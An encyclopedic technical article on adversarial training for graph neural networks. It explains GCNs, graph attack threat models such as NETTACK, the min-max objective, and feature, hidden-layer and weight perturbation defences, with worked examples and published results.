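# Adversarial training for graph neural networks

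## Graph neural networks, attacks on them and the min-max problem

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model on inputs that an algorithm has altered to raise the model's loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. At each training step, the algorithm searches for an alteration that raises the current model's loss, and training then adjusts the weights to lower it. The method was developed in image classification, where it is one of the few defences that have lasted. Graph neural networks are models for data made of objects and links, such as social networks, molecules and papers that cite one another. An attacker can tamper with such data by changing the links, which photographs do not have. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of fraudsters who fake connections to customers with good credit to evade a fraud detector.

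It is less clear whether adversarial training helps much on graphs. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that it had not yet stood out as a defence against changed links, and found that one earlier method's gains came largely from how it was tested. Judging whether it helps requires knowing what a graph neural network computes, what an attacker may change, and what problem the training is meant to solve.

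### Graphs and the graph convolutional network

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. The usual test case is Cora, a collection of 2,708 scientific papers with 5,429 citation links, where each paper is a node and each citation an edge. Each node also has 1,433 features, numbers that record which words occur in the paper. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per paper. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every paper, with a 1 where a citation links the two and a 0 elsewhere. The task, node classification, is to predict which of seven subject classes each paper belongs to, given the labels of 20 papers from each class (140 in all).

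Most graph neural networks work by message passing. As Bacciu, Errica and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Deep Learning for Graphs*, each layer computes a message from every node's current state and sends it along the node's edges, then updates each node's state from the messages that arrived. Neighbours come in no particular order, so the update combines their messages with a function such as a sum or a mean, which gives the same result in any order. After one layer a node's state depends on its neighbours, and after two it also depends on their neighbours.

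The standard model of this kind is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. With two layers it has the formula

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\hat A X W^{(0)}\big)\,W^{(1)}\Big).$$

The weight matrix $W^{(0)}$ turns each paper's 1,433 word indicators into 16 numbers. Multiplication by $\hat A$ is the message passing step, which replaces a paper's 16 numbers with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours'. ReLU then sets negative values to zero. The second layer repeats the process with $W^{(1)}$ and produces seven scores per paper, which softmax converts into probabilities.

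The normalised adjacency matrix $\hat A$ is the adjacency matrix with a self-loop added to every node, so that a paper's own words count too, and then with the entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ divided by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ is the number of edges at node $i$, including the self-loop. The division keeps the sums for heavily cited papers from becoming very large.

Training adjusts the two weight matrices by gradient descent until the loss on the 140 labelled papers is low. Kipf and Welling measured 81.5% accuracy on 1,000 test papers. The same network without the multiplication by $\hat A$ reached 55.1%. Using the citations therefore adds about 26 percentage points of accuracy, and an attacker who can edit citations can target that gain.

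### What an attacker may change

A threat model specifies when the attacker acts, what they can change, how much they can change and what they know. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph at test time, and the trained weights stay the same. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training, so the model learns from the altered version. In Cora, for example, adding a false citation would be evasion if the classifier was already trained, and poisoning if the classifier was then trained on the graph containing it.

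A feature perturbation changes the numbers attached to nodes but not the edges. A structure perturbation adds or removes edges. Jin and colleagues also list attacks that inject fake nodes. The attacker may want to lower overall accuracy or to change the prediction for one target. To change a target's prediction, the attacker can edit the target directly or, in an influencer attack, edit only other nodes.

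Attacks differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the data and the labels. A gray-box attacker has the data and labels but not the weights, and so trains a surrogate model to attack in its place. A black-box attacker has neither weights nor labels and can only query the model. These differences matter when testing a defence, because an attack computed on a surrogate can miss a weakness that an adaptive attack, computed on the defended model itself, would find.

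The budget limits the size of the change. For 0/1 data a common form is

$$\|\tilde A - A\|_0 + \|\tilde X - X\|_0 \le \Delta,$$

where the tildes mark the altered matrices and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that differ, each undirected edge counting once. For features that can take any value, a number $\varepsilon$ instead caps how far they may move. All the graphs within the budget together form the perturbation set.

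*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced NETTACK. The method trains a surrogate GCN without the ReLU, then selects the single edge or feature change that most pushes one chosen node towards a wrong class. It makes that change, rescores the allowed candidates on the altered graph, and repeats until the budget runs out.

With a budget of the target's degree plus two, and with the GCN retrained on the altered graph, the share of target papers classified correctly fell from 90% to 1% on a version of Cora. Random edges to papers of other classes left it at 61%, and influencer attacks through five neighbours left it at 67%. That budget is generous, since it is enough to delete every citation a paper has and add two false ones. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) allowed a single change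 per target, tuned the attacked models properly, and included well-connected nodes, which are harder to fool, among the targets. Under these stricter conditions, NETTACK still flipped about 30% of the correctly classified targets on Cora by evasion and 33% by poisoning. The two set-ups differ in too many ways to attribute the gap between their results to any one difference.

### The min-max objective and the training loop

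Adversarial training answers such attacks by building the attacker into the objective. In the form that Gosch and colleagues give for graphs, the problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\tilde G \in \mathcal B(G)}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,\ y_i\big).$$

Here $G=(X,A)$ is the clean graph, $\mathcal B(G)$ is the perturbation set around it, and $\tilde G$ is one altered graph from that set. The network $f_\theta$ has weights $\theta$, and $f_\theta(\tilde G)_i$ is its prediction for node $i$ on the altered graph. The loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch between this prediction and the node's true label $y_i$, and $m$ is the number of labelled nodes, 140 on Cora.

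In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the permitted graph with the highest total loss for fixed weights. In the outer minimisation, the trainer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low. If the worst-case loss were close to zero, no graph in the perturbation set could make the model misclassify a labelled node. This guarantee does not cover graphs outside the set or directly extend to unlabelled nodes.

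In practice the two halves alternate:

1. Hold the weights fixed and attack the current model, searching the perturbation set for a graph $\tilde G$ with a high loss.
2. Run the model on $\tilde G$ and compute the loss on the labelled nodes.
3. Hold $\tilde G$ fixed, take one gradient step on the weights to lower that loss, and go back to step 1.

Training must compute a new attack in every round because a change to the graph that hurts the model at its current weights may be harmless once the weights are updated. A model trained on only one perturbed graph could also overfit to that graph.

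For the attack in step 1, researchers on graphs borrowed from image classification. In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step,

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ tells, for each pixel of the image $x$, whether a higher or a lower value would raise the loss. The method keeps only that direction and moves every pixel by the full budget $\varepsilon$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for many smaller steps instead:

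$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

This is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the nearest point within the budget. It is called descent because the attacker increases the loss by descending on its negative. For CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the training attack used seven steps of size 2 with $\varepsilon=8$, on pixel values from 0 to 255. Seven steps in the same direction would change a pixel by 14, but the projection limits the change to 8.

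At large budgets, networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step examples overfitted to those examples and had no resistance to PGD. A network trained with PGD reached 87.3% clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) on CIFAR10 and 45.8% robust accuracy (accuracy under a stated attack and budget, here 20 steps of PGD with $\varepsilon=8$). Ordinary training gave their wide CIFAR10 network about 95% clean accuracy, so PGD training gave partial protection and lowered clean accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

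### What is different on a graph

In an image classifier, changing one photograph does nothing to the prediction for another. On a graph it does. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, make the reason visible by writing out a layer with altered features. In the GCN's notation,

$$\hat A (X+\Delta_X) W = \hat A X W + \hat A \Delta_X W,$$

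so the alteration $\Delta_X$ spreads through the adjacency matrix just as the features do.

Three nodes are enough to see it. Put them in a row, a–b–c, so that a and c share no edge, and give them one feature each: 1, 0 and −2. Set both weights to 1 and leave out the ReLU, as NETTACK's surrogate does. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. Counting self-loops, the nodes have 2, 3 and 2 edges, which gives

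$$\hat A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.500 & 0.408 & 0 \\ 0.408 & 0.333 & 0.408 \\ 0 & 0.408 & 0.500 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Two layers multiply the features by $\hat A$ twice. For node a, this gives 0.417 × 1 + 0.340 × 0 + 0.167 × (−2) = 0.083, which is barely positive.

| | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 0.083 | −0.340 | −0.667 |
| Feature of c changed from −2 to −3 | −0.083 | −0.680 | −1.083 |
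| Edge a–c added, features as in the original | −0.333 | −0.333 | −0.333 |

Node a switches class under either alteration, though its own feature stays the same. When only c's feature changes, a's edges also stay the same, and c is two steps away. A two-layer GCN can carry a change at most two steps, and deeper networks can carry it further. According to the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), the weakness peculiar to graph models is that changing one well-chosen edge can shift a prediction far from that edge. Before running their experiments, Zügner and colleagues had considered it possible that graph models would be more robust, since a prediction based on many nodes might be harder to change than one based on a single node.

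Edges are also either 0 or 1, so a PGD step of 0.01, which makes sense for a pixel, is meaningless for a citation. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny increase in an edge's value, but the attacker has to change the value by a full 1, which also changes the degrees of both nodes and so rescales their other edges. (In the example, the new edge a–c cuts the weight between a and b from 0.408 to 0.333.) When Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against the true change in loss, the two often disagreed, sometimes even in sign. Exhaustive search is impractical too. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers, so testing every change to one edge is barely feasible, and there are some 6.7 trillion combinations of two changes. Later attacks get around this by relaxing the edges to continuous values during the search.

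Nor are the nodes independent examples, and this alters the objective itself. Mądry and colleagues wrote theirs for images as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

with the maximum inside the average $\mathbb E$. Every image gets its own worst perturbation $\delta$ from the allowed set $\mathcal S$. In the graph version the sum sits inside the maximum, so a single altered graph has to do damage at all the labelled nodes together, out of one shared budget, and an edge that hurts one paper may help another. The dependence also blurs the line between training and test data. Cora's test papers, with their words and citations, are already in the graph during training, which complicates any measurement of robustness.

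A small change is harder to define for graphs than for photographs. In a photograph, $\varepsilon$ approximates what people can see, and hardly anyone would notice a shift of 8 in 255, but nobody can spot one extra edge by looking at a graph of thousands of nodes. Zügner and colleagues therefore used statistical rules. NETTACK rejects an edge change if the distribution of node degrees drifts measurably from the original, and it adds a word to a paper only if that word tends to occur alongside the words already there. When attacking neural-network papers, it added words such as "probabilistic" and "bayesian" under these rules, and odd ones such as "david" without them. The rules are sensible proxies for noticeability, but Gosch and colleagues consider the whole notion unclear on graphs. The perturbation set is therefore a judgement about what a plausible attacker would do, and a robust accuracy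 means little unless that set is specified.

### Why the training only approximates a solution

Even with the perturbation set agreed, the loop does not solve the min-max problem. Known methods could find the solution reliably if the loss were convex in the weights and concave in the perturbation, but a neural network's loss is neither. The inner search can stop at a local maximum while a higher one exists elsewhere in the perturbation set, and the model then trains against a weaker attack than the formula requires. To test this on images, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five examples and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This result is reassuring for pixels but provides little evidence about edges, where the gradient is a much poorer guide.

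The weight update also has a gap, because step 3 treats $\tilde G$ as fixed although the worst graph changes with the weights. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss at the maximising point. The theorem requires an exact maximiser and a smooth loss, and Mądry and colleagues conceded that they had neither. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) makes a similar concession but adds that training seems to work anyway, at least against the type of perturbation used in training.

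In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) constructed a case in which the attacker finds an optimal perturbation and the resulting update still raises the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate. Inexact attacks are therefore not the only problem. Roughly, when several perturbations tie for worst, a step that lowers the loss on one can raise it on another. They also proposed a corrected update, but reported that plain PGD training still beat it on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, which current theory cannot explain.

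The alternation can also fail to converge. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves this even for a linear classifier. Suppose a feature averages +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, and the attack budget is 0.3. If the classifier gives the feature positive weight, the attacker shifts the averages to −0.2 and +0.2. Retraining on that data makes the weight negative. The attacker then shifts the averages to +0.4 and −0.4, and retraining makes the weight positive again. With enough weak features like this one, the weights never converge, even though a stable solution exists in which the classifier ignores those features. The proof assumes that each side responds fully in every round, whereas real training takes small steps, so the swings may be smaller in practice.

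Better algorithms may not solve the general min-max problem. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) that finding even an approximate local min-max point is PPAD-complete, which puts it in the same class as computing Nash equilibria, for which no efficient method is known. Approximate local minima are easier to find in the same setting. The hardness proof relied on constraints that link the two players' moves, but adversarial training has no such constraints. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026), Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved that the problem is PPAD-hard even when each player's moves are constrained separately.

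These are worst-case theorems about functions built to be difficult, and a particular network may be much less difficult. Still, the approximation affects results in ordinary experiments. The CIFAR10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against seven-step PGD classified 50.0% of images correctly under that same attack, and 45.8% when the attacker took 20 steps.

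## Smoothing predictions by perturbing features and hidden layers

The min-max objective compares predictions with true labels, so on Cora it can use only 140 of the 2,708 papers. In 2019 several groups built on virtual adversarial training to add training terms that work without true labels, by comparing the model's predictions with one another. Their methods perturb node features or hidden layers, which can change by small amounts, so they don't need to search over edges. Most of the gains they reported are in accuracy on unperturbed data.

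### Virtual adversarial training

Virtual adversarial training finds the small change to an input that most alters the model's current prediction, whether or not that prediction is right. It then trains the model to alter its prediction less in response to that change. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues proposed the method for ordinary neural networks in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) and described it more fully in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017).

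Write $p(x,\theta)$ for the class probabilities that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to input $x$, and $\hat\theta$ for the current weights, which stay fixed during the search. The perturbation is

$$r_{\text{vadv}} = \arg\max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon} D\big[p(x,\hat\theta),\ p(x+r,\hat\theta)\big].$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. Ordinary adversarial training would have the true label in the first slot. The model's own prediction takes its place as a "virtual" label, so the search works on unlabelled examples too. Training then minimises

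$$\ell(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{x} D\big[p(x,\hat\theta),\ p(x+r_{\text{vadv}},\theta)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the usual loss on the labelled examples, the sum runs over all $N$ examples, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the smoothing.

A gradient step cannot start the search. At $r=0$ the two predictions are identical, so $D$ is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Close to that point, $D\approx\tfrac12 r^\top H r$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, and the worst direction is the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue. Power iteration finds it approximately. Start with a random unit vector $d$, multiply it by $H$, rescale the result to length one, and repeat. The part of $d$ that lies along the top eigenvector grows fastest. There is no need to compute $H$ itself, because the gradient of $D$ a tiny distance $\xi$ away from zero is nearly proportional to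 $Hd$:

$$d \leftarrow \frac{\nabla_r D\,|_{r=\xi d}}{\big\|\nabla_r D\,|_{r=\xi d}\big\|_2},\qquad r_{\text{vadv}}\approx\varepsilon d.$$

Suppose $H$ has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and the random start has components 0.6 and 0.8 along the two eigenvectors. One iteration changes them to about 0.95 and 0.32 and raises $d^\top H d$ from 2.08 to 3.70, where the maximum is 4. Miyato and colleagues found one iteration sufficient on their benchmarks, so each training step needs three backpropagations.

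They also ran the method with no iterations, which amounts to smoothing against random noise. For images, the choice of direction mattered a good deal. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error rate was 18.6% with random noise and 14.9% with virtual adversarial training. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the rates with 100 labels were 6.8% and 1.4%.

### Perturbing many nodes at once

Overlapping neighbourhoods cause a problem when virtual adversarial training is applied directly to a graph. In a two-layer GCN, the perturbation computed for one node alters the features of every node within two steps of it. Deng, Dong and Zhu (2019), in *Batch Virtual Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, pointed out that when training computes perturbations for all nodes together, those for nearby nodes are added to the same features. The total can exceed $\varepsilon$, and it need not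 be in the direction that most changes any node's prediction.

They offered two remedies. The sample-based version, S-BVAT, picks 100 nodes at random such that any two are more than four links apart (for a two-layer GCN). Their neighbourhoods then share no nodes, and one power iteration can handle all 100 at once. The optimisation-based version, O-BVAT, keeps every node and treats the perturbation as one matrix $R$ of the same shape as the feature matrix. Ten steps of the Adam optimiser search for the $R$ that maximises

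$$\frac1N\sum_{u} D\big[p_u(X,\hat\theta),\ p_u(X+R,\hat\theta)\big]-\gamma\|R\|_F^2,$$

where $p_u$ is the prediction for node $u$ and $\|R\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $R$. The penalty $\gamma$ discourages large perturbations but sets no limit, so O-BVAT has no perturbation set in the strict sense. Deng and colleagues also added a term that rewards confident predictions on all nodes, which is common in training with few labels.

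The table gives their test accuracies in per cent. Citeseer and Pubmed are citation networks like Cora, and NELL is a graph of 65,755 nodes extracted from a knowledge base.

| Training | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | NELL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 81.5 | 70.3 | 79.0 | 66.0 |
| Random perturbations | 82.3 | 71.4 | 79.2 | 65.9 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 82.8 | 73.0 | 79.5 | 66.0 |
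| S-BVAT | 83.4 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 66.0 |
| O-BVAT | 83.6 | 74.0 | 79.9 | 67.1 |

O-BVAT gains 2.1 points on Cora, while random noise alone gains 0.8, though the noise results had a standard deviation of 2 points across runs. The adversarial direction seems to improve on random noise, but by less than it did on images.

Deng and colleagues checked that both versions found perturbations with a higher divergence than plain virtual adversarial training did, and that models trained with either version changed their predictions less under that version's own perturbations. These results confirm that the optimisation worked, but the experiments included no outside attacks, so they provide little evidence about robustness to an attacker who edits words or citations. *Virtual Adversarial Training on Graph Convolutional Networks in Node Classification* (2019), from the same month, similarly aimed to improve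 a GCN's accuracy by using unlabelled nodes.

### Penalising disagreement between neighbours

Feng, He and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Adversarial Training*, brought the edges into the smoothing term. Their method, GraphAT, looks for the feature perturbation that pushes a node's prediction furthest from its neighbours' predictions, and trains the model to keep them close:

$$\min_\theta\ \ell(\theta)+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i} D\big[f_\theta(x_i+r_i),\,f_\theta(x_j)\big],$$

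$$r_i=\arg\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i} D\big[f_{\hat\theta}(x_i+r),\,f_{\hat\theta}(x_j)\big].$$

$\mathcal N_i$ is the set of node $i$'s neighbours, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The method samples between one and three neighbours for each node. Two neighbours rarely have identical predictions, so the gradient at $r=0$ is usually nonzero, and the method can use one gradient step rescaled to length $\varepsilon$ instead of the power iteration. An extended version, GraphVAT, adds a virtual adversarial term for each node, using the true label instead of the prediction where a label exists.

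| Training | Citeseer | Cora | NELL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 69.3 | 81.4 | 61.2 |
| Virtual adversarial term only | 72.4 | 79.3 | 63.3 |
| GraphAT | 73.4 | 82.5 | 62.3 |
| GraphVAT | 73.7 | 82.6 | 64.7 |

The 4.51% improvement given in the paper's abstract is the average of three relative gains. GraphVAT's average gain is about 3 percentage points. Nodes with one or two links benefited most, while nodes with six or more did not benefit on Cora or NELL.

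Feng and colleagues found that the virtual adversarial term alone lowered accuracy on Cora by 2 points, whereas Deng and colleagues had found a gain of 1.3 points from much the same idea. Feng and colleagues switched off dropout (the random disabling of units during training) for their adversarial methods, while Deng and colleagues kept it and added the confidence term. These differences in set-up could have outweighed the effect of the method.

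All these accuracies are for clean graphs, and the method perturbs only features. Feng and colleagues decided against training on the edge attacks available at the time because those attacks build a separate altered graph for every target node, which would take too much memory.

GraphAT also assumes that neighbours belong to the same class. That holds for 81% of edges in Cora but only 22% in Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages classified by traffic. When Yang and colleagues ran GraphAT as a baseline, it raised a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 87.3% to 88.4% but lowered it on Squirrel from 50.7% to 27.9%. (Their table labels the method "VAT", but their description cites Feng and colleagues.) Poor tuning may explain part of the drop, but penalising disagreement between neighbours is unsuitable for a graph where most edges join different classes.

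### Perturbing the first hidden layer

*Latent Adversarial Training of Graph Convolution Networks* (Jin and Zhang, 2019) introduced LAT-GCN, a method designed to protect against edge changes without having to compute them. It perturbs the output of the first layer, $H=\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W^{(0)})$. Jin and Zhang argued that perturbing this matrix indirectly represents changes to both features and edges, because it combines the two and takes continuous values. The survey by Jin and colleagues repeats the argument.

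The idea came from text classification. Words, like edges, are discrete, so researchers had perturbed word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network. Jin and Zhang acknowledge that those researchers offered the technique only as a regulariser, a training term that curbs overfitting, because a perturbed embedding matches no actual word. Jin and Zhang responded that perturbations of a hidden layer should at least stay close to realistic data.

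LAT-GCN adds to the ordinary loss the term

$$\gamma\ \max_{\|\zeta_i\|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for all } i}\ \big\|\hat A\,\zeta\,W^{(1)}\big\|_F^2,$$

which measures how far the class scores move when each node's hidden values shift by at most $\varepsilon$. Jin and Zhang search for the worst $\zeta$ with Adam, but the maximum has an exact formula. The entries of $\hat A$ are never negative, so the shifts do the most damage when every node's shift points the same way, along the direction that $W^{(1)}$ stretches most. The maximum is then

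$$\varepsilon^2\,\sigma_1\big(W^{(1)}\big)^2\ \sum_i\Big(\sum_j \hat A_{ij}\Big)^2,$$

where $\sigma_1(W^{(1)})$ is the largest factor by which $W^{(1)}$ can stretch a vector. The sum over $i$ is a constant of the graph. With an exact inner maximisation, latent adversarial training is therefore a penalty on the size of the output weights, a close relative of ordinary weight decay. Features, labels and the first layer play no part in it. Doubling $W^{(0)}$ and halving $W^{(1)}$ would leave every prediction unchanged and cut the penalty to a quarter, so the term has a firm effect only if something else restrains the first layer.

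Over 20 random divisions of the data, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 82.3% on Cora and from 70.9% to 72.1% on Citeseer, but fell from 79.0% to 78.8% on Pubmed. Jin and Zhang also ran NETTACK as an evasion attack on 100 test nodes in each of four citation graphs, with a budget equal to the target's degree. On Cora, they also varied the budget from 1 to 10. NETTACK succeeded less often against LAT-GCN than against the ordinary GCN, whether it changed only edges or both edges and features. However, NETTACK's surrogate does not account for the latent training, so an adaptive attack could do better.

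### When a hidden-layer shift matches an edge change

The claim that a hidden-layer perturbation can stand in for an edge change has a basis in a simple identity. If an attacker turns $\hat A$ into $\hat A+\Delta_A$, then before the ReLU

$$(\hat A+\Delta_A)XW^{(0)}=\hat AXW^{(0)}+\Delta_A XW^{(0)}.$$

Every edge change thus shifts the first embedding, the values that the first layer computes for the nodes, but a shift matches an edge change only if it equals $\Delta_A XW^{(0)}$ for some $\Delta_A$ that a permitted edit would produce. On Cora, the first embedding has 2,708 × 16 = 43,328 entries, and a latent perturbation may vary all of them continuously. Single edge edits can produce only about 3.7 million isolated points in that space.

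The three-node graph a–b–c has features 1, 0 and −2, with both weights set to 1. It is small enough that every single edit can be listed. Its first-layer values are 0.500, −0.408 and −1.000, and the edits shift them as follows.

| Edit | Shift at a | Shift at b | Shift at c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a–c | −0.833 | +0.075 | +0.667 |
| Remove a–b | +0.500 | −0.592 | 0 |
| Remove b–c | 0 | +0.908 | −1.000 |

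These shifts are large, and they come in fixed combinations. If the limit $\varepsilon$ per node is below 0.592, the latent perturbation set contains no edge change. At $\varepsilon=1$ it contains all three, but also infinitely many shifts that no edit can cause, such as moving a by −0.1 without moving b or c. Training against such a large set would cover these edits at the first layer, but most of the training would go toward resisting impossible attacks, which would probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

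The second layer also uses the edges, but LAT-GCN keeps the clean $\hat A$ there. Adding edge a–c changes node a's final score from 0.083 to −0.333. Shifting the first embedding while keeping the old edges in the second layer gives −0.303, which is close. Removing edge a–b isolates node a and raises its score to 1.000, but the same approximation gives 0.092, missing nearly the whole effect.

Jin and Zhang note that only the product $\gamma\varepsilon^2$ affects LAT-GCN's training, so $\varepsilon$ helps set the strength of a penalty and does not really define a set of attacks. LAT-GCN does lower NETTACK's success rate, but general smoothing is a more likely cause than any resemblance between the perturbations and edge changes.

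### Perturbing the weights

Adversarial weight perturbation leaves the graph alone and alters the model. Within a radius $\rho$, it looks for the change to the weights that most raises the training loss, and then lowers the loss at that point:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ L(\theta+\delta;\,A,X).$$

Adversarial weight perturbation favours flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss and accuracy on new data tends to be better. Wu, Bojchevski and Huang (2022), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Improves Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, found that the plain method fails when the perturbations are larger. With perturbations up to half the size of each layer's weights, accuracy on Cora fell from 84% to 41%. The perturbed weights make one class's score much larger than the others, so the softmax output becomes almost certain and the gradient vanishes.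 Their version, WT-AWP, perturbs only the first layer and mixes the perturbed loss with the ordinary one.

WT-AWP raised a GCN's clean accuracy on Cora from 84.1% to 85.2%, averaged over 200 runs. It also raised accuracy under a PGD evasion attack that changed 5% of the edges, from 79.9% to 81.0%. The attack therefore lowered accuracy by about 4.2 points with or without WT-AWP. The evidence for robustness is stronger on Polblogs, a network of political blogs, where WT-AWP raised accuracy by 2.2 points with 10% of edges changed and only 0.2 on the clean graph. Wu and colleagues also computed certificates, which guarantee that a prediction survives any change up to a given size. On Cora, WT-AWP improved the certificates for feature changes and left those for edge changes roughly unchanged. *CAP* (2021) perturbs weights and features together, also to improve generalisation.

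### PerturbEmbedding

Yang and colleagues proposed to unite these approaches in one method, PerturbEmbedding, which adds a perturbation $\Delta_H$ to the output of every hidden layer. They argue that changes to edges, features and weights are all special cases, since each one shifts a layer's output by some amount:

| Change | Shift in the layer's output |
|---|---|
| Edges, $\hat A+\Delta_A$ | $\Delta_A X W$ |
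| Features, $X+\Delta_X$ | $\hat A\,\Delta_X W$ |
| Weights, $W+\Delta_W$ | $\hat A H\,\Delta_W$ |

These identities leave out the activation function. With the ReLU included, a matching $\Delta_H$ still exists for any single change, namely the new output minus the old one, but the simple formulas no longer hold. In the three-node graph, adding the edge a–c shifts the values at a, b and c by −0.833, 0.075 and 0.667 before the ReLU, and by −0.5, 0 and 0 after it. The values at b and c don't change after the ReLU because they are negative both before and after the edit, so the ReLU sets them to zero each time. A perturbation added after the ReLU can make hidden values negative, which no change to edges, features or weights could do. In a graph attention network (GAT), the weight of each edge depends on the features, so changing the features also changes the mixing matrix, and the second identity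 fails even before the activation.

The larger difficulty is that a ball around $H$ is a different set from all the shifts that a budget of edge, feature or weight changes can produce. A weight change, for instance, moves all the nodes through one shared matrix, while the ball lets each node move separately. An edge change also shifts every layer at once in a coordinated way, which independent perturbations of each layer do not reproduce. Adversarial training depends on the worst case within a set, and the worst points of the ball and of the achievable shifts will usually differ, so training on one set is not equivalent to training on the other.

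Yang and colleagues applied the method more narrowly than they described it. In the GCN and the GAT, they perturbed only the first layer's output, as in LAT-GCN. They perturbed every hidden layer only in LINKX, a model that processes features and edges in separate branches before combining them.

PerturbEmbedding comes in two forms. The random form adds noise of limited size. The adversarial form trains a second network, the generator, whose input is the hidden layer and whose output is a perturbation within the size limit $\delta_H$:

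$$\min_\theta\ \max_\beta\ L(X,A,W,H+\Delta_H),\qquad \Delta_H=\mathrm{Generator}_\beta(H),\quad \|\Delta_H\|_p\le\delta_H.$$

In each cycle of $T$ steps, the graph network's weights $\theta$ take $T-1$ gradient steps to lower the loss, and then the generator's weights $\beta$ take one to raise it. A trained generator produces a perturbation in a single pass, whereas PGD needs a new series of gradient steps every time. But the generator learns more slowly than the model it attacks, so its perturbations may fall well short of the worst case. Yang and colleagues also built a generator for edges, which scores each pair of nodes and removes the highest-scoring fraction of existing edges, so it can never add one.

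The next table compares GCN accuracies on clean graphs, in per cent. FLAG augments node features with gradient-based perturbations. The plain GCN scores higher on Cora than in the earlier tables because the training sets contain about half of the nodes or more.

| Training | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Chameleon | Squirrel | Film | Penn94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 87.3 | 76.7 | 87.4 | 64.6 | 50.7 | 29.1 | 82.1 |
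| FLAG | 87.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 | 66.5 | 50.1 | 29.2 | out of memory |
| PerturbEmbedding, random | 88.1 | 78.0 | 88.0 | 67.9 | 51.1 | 30.3 | 83.0 |
| PerturbEmbedding, generator | 87.8 | 78.6 | 87.9 | 68.5 | 56.5 | 29.4 | 82.7 |

When Yang and colleagues compared their method with FLAG and other baselines, they used whichever of its two forms did better on each graph. This favors their method, though either form alone would still have beaten FLAG on all six graphs where FLAG ran. On Cora, Pubmed and Film, the generator's lead over FLAG is smaller than the spread between runs. On Citeseer, FLAG did worse than the plain GCN, which may mean that it was poorly tuned. The table of baselines also appears to contain at least one error, because the accuracy and standard deviation for "VAT" on Film are identical to the plain GCN's.

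Across three models and seven graphs, random noise gave the higher accuracy in 11 cases and the generator in 10. Searching for harmful perturbations improved accuracy little more than random noise did, except for the GCN on Squirrel, where the generator was ahead by more than 5 points. Either the generator is a weak attacker or the gains in clean accuracy come mostly from regularisation. The choice of what to perturb also mattered less for the GCN than the theory suggests. Perturbing the embedding beat perturbing features, edges or weights in 26 of 28 comparisons on the GAT and LINKX, but in only 8 of 14 on the GCN.

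Yang and colleagues tested robustness by adding up to 30% random edges to Citeseer and Chameleon, and reported that PerturbEmbedding continued to outperform the other kinds of perturbation. They also attacked 5% of the edges in Cora, Citeseer and Chameleon with PGD and with Metattack, a poisoning attack that aims to lower overall accuracy. They presented those results as bar charts without accuracy figures, and their numerical comparison with FLAG covers only clean graphs.

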